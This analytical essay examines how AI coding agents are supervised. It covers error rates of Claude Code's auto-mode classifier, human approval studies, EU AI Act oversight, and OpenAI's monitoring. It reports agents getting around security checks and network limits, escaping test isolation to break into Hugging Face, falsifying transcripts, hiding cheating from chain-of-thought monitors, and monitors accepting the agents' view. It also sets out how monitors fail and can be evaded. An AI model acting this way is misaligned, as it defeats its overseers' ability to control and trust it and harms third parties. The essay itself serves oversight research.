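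Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier some of this context in other ways. The classifier now reads CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a push would send code to a public or a private destination. This seems a sensible way to make up for the missing context, because the classifier gets facts about the environment without relying on the agent's account of them.

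A restriction that the user states in a message can also be lost. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it has to find the message again at every check. Claude Code may remove the message when it condenses a long conversation to save space, and the restriction then no longer applies. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permission rule instead.

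### What the reasoned check gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. It used 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
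| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check reviews only the actions that the filter flags, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the filter let through. The check therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. The filter had flagged more than half of the missed overeager actions, but the check released them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

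The 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the actions were selected. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

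Whether the reasoned check is worth having depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 calls, the reasoned check would prevent about 8,100 false blocks and let through about 10 more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile if one dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. Deleting a scratch file clearly does less harm than that, but deleting customer records probably does more. Even so, the filter can't run alone, because its 8.5% false-block rate would produce 20 false blocks after about 235 calls, and the user would be back to answering prompts.

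Even a rate of 0.4% adds up. If false blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in a session of 200 calls is

$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 0.55.$$

If every block halted the run, more than half of such sessions would stop because of a false block. Because the agent can continue after a denial, a false block usually leads to just one retry. At this rate, the agent would make about 5,000 calls before it accumulated 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row are more likely than they would be if blocks were independent, since a classifier that lacks information about a company's systems will probably block the second attempt for the same reason as the first.

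Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Gusto, a payroll company, had at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, false alarms alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if each session had only 26 calls. The classifier may have improved since March, but we can't tell from a count of denials how many were justified.

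### People approving the same commands

In March, Anthropic described a 17% miss rate as much better for users who had turned the checks off, but arguably worse for those who reviewed every action carefully. In an August post, it argued that few users review every action carefully.

By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That rate is only weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% of them were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

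To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.) The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reported totals also show how the two overlap:

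| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejects** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approves** | 800 | 110 |

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a tool that merely prompted them less often would still let most of them through.

Having a person check whatever the classifier allows wouldn't have helped much either. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 89.6% of the commands. Some of the commands the classifier misses probably look harmless to people too.

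Anthropic was studying its own product and had already taken a position. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying before the results came out that the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The testers also worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. A developer in charge of a production database might read the prompts more carefully, or less carefully after months of harmless ones. And since each tester saw only one planted command, the study can't show whether some reviewers are reliably good.

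The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier too. A dangerous command swapped into an ordinary session is probably unrelated to the user's request, and the classifier mainly looks for that mismatch. Real overeager actions look more like reasonable problem-solving. The post also gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this study, which matters because a reviewer who rejected every prompt would have caught all 1,053 commands. With a gap of 75 points, these limits seem unlikely to reverse the result for users who click through prompts. But careful review by someone who knows the system remains largely untested, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to production systems.

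Data from real sessions also favor auto mode over manual approval, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The flagged sessions also aren't a random sample of all sessions.

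Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed. The attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models with no safeguards, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher's attacks from later in August that succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

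On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The figures above apply only to Claude Code. An assistant that sends messages or changes documents takes different actions, often without version control to undo them, so its error rates need to be measured separately.

### When it is unclear what the user permitted

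Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this situation in the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, clean up stored files, delete code branches or restart services. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the agent might affect and how high the stakes were.

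Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change and what it had to leave alone, and the two were deliberately similar. In one task the agent could cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). The paper's percentages imply this breakdown:

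| | Unauthorized actions let through | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project (not reviewed) | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The first row results from the rule that lets project edits through. The simulated environments kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the records file directly, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, because the agent was using the most natural tool it had. Version control offers little protection if such an edit takes effect before anyone looks at it.

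The second row is more worrying. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorized ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence that the agent had overstepped. (The 32% is somewhat inflated because the agent retried blocked commands one target at a time, and each retry counted as a new action.) Auto mode blocked 9% of authorized actions in the low-risk settings and 35% in the high-risk ones. For unauthorized actions, the rate rose from 12% to 25%.

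The classifier also seemed more likely to flag commands with many targets than precise ones. The miss rate was 94% for tasks with a single named target and 78% for tasks that called for a broad selection, though part of this difference came from the mix of tasks. Ji and colleagues infer that the classifier responds to a command's scope without checking whether the user authorized each target. It could hardly check this from what it reads, because two job names may differ by one letter, and only the computing cluster's reply, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input, would show which job belongs to the user.

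Ji and colleagues note that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from 52 selected actions in ordinary work, where the overstepping had been obvious enough for someone to notice. Their own tasks put permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the distinction hard. They also count unreviewed file edits as misses, which raises the rate from 70% to 81%. One kind of task, cleaning up stored files, produced 84 of the 142 unauthorized actions and 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would have been 64%.

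The test used one agent model, simulated command-line tools and a single run of each request. A language model judged which actions were authorized, but it agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled cases. The results are for auto mode in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier a different default model, additional rules and more context.

The gap for file edits has narrowed but not closed. By November the classifier reviewed edits to certain protected files. It also checked some harmful changes, such as a script that would leak a secret, when the agent committed or pushed them. Neither check covers an ordinary project file that a live system reads directly. A team with such files can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before changing them.

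A team's own miss rate depends on how often the agent has to choose between similar targets and whether the user's messages contain enough information to identify the right one, so the team can't predict it from either of these miss rates.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The evidence on how people approve commands is also relevant to European law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, override or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

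The article applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI used for purposes the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A coding agent that repairs test suites doesn't become high-risk merely by acting without approval.

The duties have also not begun. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

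Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, and the approval data suggest that a prompt before each one isn't the safest way to comply. The testers could refuse any command, but they refused only about one dangerous command in seven. They had no warning of what to look for, so trained overseers might do better. Still, a provider that relies on prompts should measure how many planted errors its overseers catch before calling the oversight effective.

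The Act requires oversight by people, so an automatic check can't take over the duty. Such a check could leave people fewer decisions to make, which should help a little with fatigue, but they would still have to examine some decisions themselves. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, so asking about a few large decisions may be more useful than asking about hundreds of small ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans its users catch.

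## Supervising agents that run for hours or days

Claude Code's auto mode judges risky actions one at a time and doesn't review the main agent's run as a whole. That may be enough for a twenty-minute repair, because the user will soon see the result. But an agent that works through a weekend can take thousands of actions before anyone looks, and the run can go badly wrong even if each action is acceptable.

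Actions that are acceptable individually can add up to a problem. Suppose a user lets an agent rent computing power for experiments at up to $20 per rental. 500 rentals over a weekend could cost $10,000. A running total would catch this if someone thought to add one. Forgotten instructions are harder to catch, because an action can be a sensible next step towards the goal and still break a restriction that the user stated two days earlier.

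An agent can also work towards an outcome that nobody would approve through steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one run, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. After a security check blocked the first attempt, the model changed its approach so that the check would not block it again. It said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check. A supervisor following the whole run could have read those statements, but the check examined only the current action.

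Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In another run, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's public instructions said to post them on a public site. It spent an hour finding a way around its network restrictions and then published the results. Restrictions that were enough to stop earlier models may only delay an agent that keeps trying for that long.

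### Reading the session after it ends

OpenAI already had a monitor that read whole sessions of its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the version the company disclosed in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, then assigns a category and a severity and sends suspicious cases to people.

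This monitor can detect a harmful sequence of actions but can't interrupt it. If an agent does something harmful at 10 a.m. on Monday and its session ends at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, the alert could arrive more than 55 hours after the harm.

In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and covered more than 99.9% of the coding traffic. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported and found others that they hadn't reported.

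Some of the alerts led to useful fixes. In one session, an agent tried several ways around an access restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. After it reworded the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't disappear.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. Suppose the monitor flagged 1,000 of 20 million sessions, and people read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions without finding a problem. About 3 in 10,000 unflagged sessions could still be bad (the upper end of a 95% interval), or 6,000 in total. Even if all 1,000 flags were correct, the monitor might have missed 86% of the bad sessions.

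The monitor's agreement with employees' reports is weak evidence of how well it detects misbehaviour, since employees tend to report what is easy to notice. Testing it on planted misbehaviour gives a better estimate. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI notes that the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

### Following the run as it happens

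The model for very long tasks exposed gaps in OpenAI's evaluations as well as its monitoring. During initial, limited internal use, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, which had been a weakness, and gave users a clearer view of what a session had done.

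OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards during that time.

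OpenAI gives no detection rate, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 10% to 40% or from 50% to 95%. The replay probably also overstates how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure, because they were developed in response to the same incidents. OpenAI notes that the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour again, which makes the comparison with the original runs inexact. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate either, though it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

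The severity of the misses is also debatable. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Losing those processes might have been a minor problem anyway. Still, anyone predicting what the monitor will miss should judge the command by what it would normally do, since the next one may not time out.

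Pausing a long run is better than stopping it, because a false alarm then wastes waiting time rather than two days of work. However, the user then decides whether to continue, and the user wants the task finished and may not be the person the agent would harm. Claude Code's users approved nearly all permission prompts. They paid more attention to plans, and might do the same for a rare alert about a whole run, but OpenAI reports no data on how often users continue a session they should have ended.

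### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published this account, its staff found evidence linking some of its other agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They got around both limits, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly looking for information about how their test was scored.

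METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

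OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They covered internal coding agents and many of the training runs for its most advanced models. The figure of less than 0.1% uncovered in March was a share of coding traffic, so it gave no information about evaluations. (In August, OpenAI described even its coverage of internal coding as "a significant majority", which is hard to square with the March figure.)

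People at OpenAI did receive warnings from other sources. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
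| 5 July | An outage led responders to signs that someone had administrator access to a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |

Monitoring worked in June, when responders traced the alert to the right evaluation two weeks before the break-in. The evaluation continued, however, which was a failure of control. A better detector would not have solved that problem or the second one, which was that knowledge of the message board stayed with the people who had seen it. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

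The incident also began with agents failing to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group, so a task in it was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

These agents were in much the same position as the coding agent at step 40, but they had far more time and the skill to break out of their environment. A supervisor that ended hopeless runs just to save tokens would probably have stopped many of the agents that started the trouble, without needing to understand computer security. The usual calculation of whether more thinking is worthwhile leaves out this benefit. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and stop.

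Checks on single actions would have helped too. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an auto-review mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on recordings from the incident, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Such checks are not enough for long runs, but they are still useful as one layer of supervision.

Even a monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory could miss part of a group effort. One agent found login credentials and posted them, some agents used them, and others coordinated the work. METR had to trace messages across transcripts to reconstruct what the group was doing. A live supervisor would need to combine evidence across runs, or at least notice when agents that should be working alone were communicating.

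### Pausing unless the alarm is clearly false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a broader monitoring system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect a possible problem, they pass it to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For its newer model Astra, the requirement also covers all other use with tools.

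OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. This overhead is manageable only because the system rarely calls on the slower investigators. But as in auto mode, they can't catch what the first stage misses.

The rules for responding have changed more than the detectors have. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

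A simple calculation supports the new default. If a pause wastes $10,000 of computing time and would prevent a break-in that does $10 million of damage, the team should pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 1,000. Few investigators could establish within half an hour that the chance is lower than that.

The rule can still fail if there are too many false alarms. With 20 million runs in five months, a monitor that falsely paged someone on about 1 run in 1,000 would send about 130 false pages a day. At March's rate of moderate alerts, it would send about seven. A team could investigate seven pages a day properly, but with 130 it would probably start dismissing them, as Claude Code's users dismissed permission prompts.

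In a related criticism, Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting trouble in one trajectory is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. He concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection. The incident doesn't establish this, because the monitors weren't running. But his criticism does identify the missing evidence, which is the new system's false-alarm rate at full scale.

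OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote about their plans in detail. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after improving the monitoring used in its investigation specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. METR did not assess whether the safeguards would have worked. The page would also have prevented the break-in only if someone had acted on it.

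### Agents that react to being watched

Nelson and Narens assumed that the object level has no model of the meta level, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident had one, and it was wrong. Some had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept working for days and attacked Hugging Face, partly to find out how to deceive the scorer they expected.

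Some agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. The cases it found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or different logs. A supervisor should take its record of the agent's actions from a system that the agent can't alter.

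METR noticed that the agents did not seem to try to change their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but one possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may never have learned to treat them as text a grader would read.

An experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025 shows why this practice matters. Researchers were training a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, GPT-4o, was good at detecting this from the chain of thought. The researchers then penalised the reasoning model whenever GPT-4o flagged cheating. With enough of this training, the reasoning model learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought while it continued to cheat.

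Penalties of this kind can make supervision look better as it gets worse. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches it in 90. After training against the monitor, the agent cheats in 40 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches it in 4. Alerts have fallen by 96%, but cheating has fallen by only 60%, and undetected cases have risen from 10 to 36.

Keeping chains of thought away from the graders that determine rewards removes the direct incentive to hide reasoning, but indirect incentives can remain. If developers repeatedly change the training until a monitor stops raising alerts, they may select a model that the monitor can't read. Developers can guard against this by keeping a separate monitor that never influences training and comparing its findings with those of the everyday monitor. If the everyday monitor's alerts fall much faster than the separate monitor's, the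 model may be learning to avoid the everyday monitor rather than to behave better.

### A model whose reasoning reveals less

Even without such penalties, chains of thought may become less informative. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models.

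Monitorability here means how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the card at length, OpenAI measured it under ordinary conditions and while giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It bases this conclusion largely on tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors.

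OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. For a difficult plan, the model would presumably still have to write out some of the work, where a monitor could see it. This is less reassuring for an agent that runs for days, since much of a long run is easy steps. But the agent might still have to write something down to coordinate those steps, which is another reason to monitor the whole run.

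OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. This doesn't establish that Astra is safer to supervise, because a monitor may also catch a smaller share of its violations. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 9, leaving one case unnoticed. If a newer model misbehaves in only 5 of 10,000 runs but the monitor catches 2, three cases go unnoticed. Developers therefore have to track misbehaviour and detection rates separately.

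Forkast, a news site, reports that "controllability" of the chain of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra, and treats the rise as an improvement. The term generally means how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A large increase would be bad news for a supervisor, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request is better able to leave out what a monitor looks for. The increase wouldn't show that Astra does this unprompted.

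Part of the concern is that Astra can do more of its computation without it appearing as text. It uses a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next token. The safety researchers interviewed by Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the models' reasoning. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

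A supervisor for such models has to rely more on evidence other than the agent's own writing, such as records of its actions and the output of classifiers like those in OpenAI's new system. Those classifiers read internal activity and could in principle detect a problem that never appears in the text. They would probably need fresh testing for each new design, because a pattern that indicates deception in one network may not indicate it in another.

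### Choosing a monitor from the same family

Many of these monitors run on the same models as the agents they supervise, or on closely related ones. METR's investigation illustrates the risk. Its researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. So they had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

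The reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second reviewer to look again, and the second reviewer suggested that the original review might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

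METR saw no specific case of a reviewer lying, but it isn't confident it would have noticed one. It had no comparable review by a model from another developer, so the errors could come from shared training or from a more general tendency of language models to accept the account they are given. METR thinks better prompts could have reduced some of the problems, which suggests that the choice of model was not the only cause.

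Developers still have good reason to use the strongest available model as the monitor, even if it comes from the same family as the agent. A monitor has to understand what the agent is doing, and even GPT-5.6 Sol missed several cases of falsified records because the methods were complex. A weaker model would probably have missed more. Developers can also give their own model access to confidential code and raw chains of thought without sending them to a competitor.

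Supporters of this approach can also argue that the misbehaviour seen so far comes mostly from trying too hard to finish an assigned task, so a monitor assigned to find violations might pursue that task just as hard, even against a copy of itself. This argument has some force, but the Hugging Face incident weakens it. METR's analysis listed helping other agents as a motive in 21 of 100 runs that joined the attack, and some agents gave up their own chance of success to test ideas for the group. The incident doesn't show that a monitor would side with an agent, because those agents had similar goals and a monitor would have a different assignment. But it does mean that we can't safely assume a model will attend only to its own task.

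The main argument for diversity is that related models share blind spots. If one agent discovers how to mislead the monitor, the same method could work for every other agent under that monitor. The 2025 experiment is encouraging because GPT-4o caught much of the cheating by a stronger model. It was able to because the agent wrote its intentions in plain language. As chains of thought reveal less, a weaker monitor loses that advantage, and the argument for a stronger one grows.

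A developer doesn't have to choose only one. If a first monitor misses a share $m_1$ of bad runs, then adding a second leaves

$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 \times \Pr(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

The second monitor's overall accuracy matters less than what it catches among the first one's misses. Suppose a strong monitor from the agent's own family misses 10 bad runs out of 100:

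| Second monitor | Bad runs it misses alone | First monitor's 10 misses that it catches | Bad runs missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the strong monitor | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| A weaker model from another developer | 25 | 4 | 6 |

The weaker model is the better addition here, although it would be the worse choice if only one monitor could run. It adds false alarms, so a developer has to compare those with the three extra runs it catches. The developer can't get these numbers from ordinary traffic, because nobody knows which runs the monitors missed there, and so has to plant bad runs and record which monitors flag each one.
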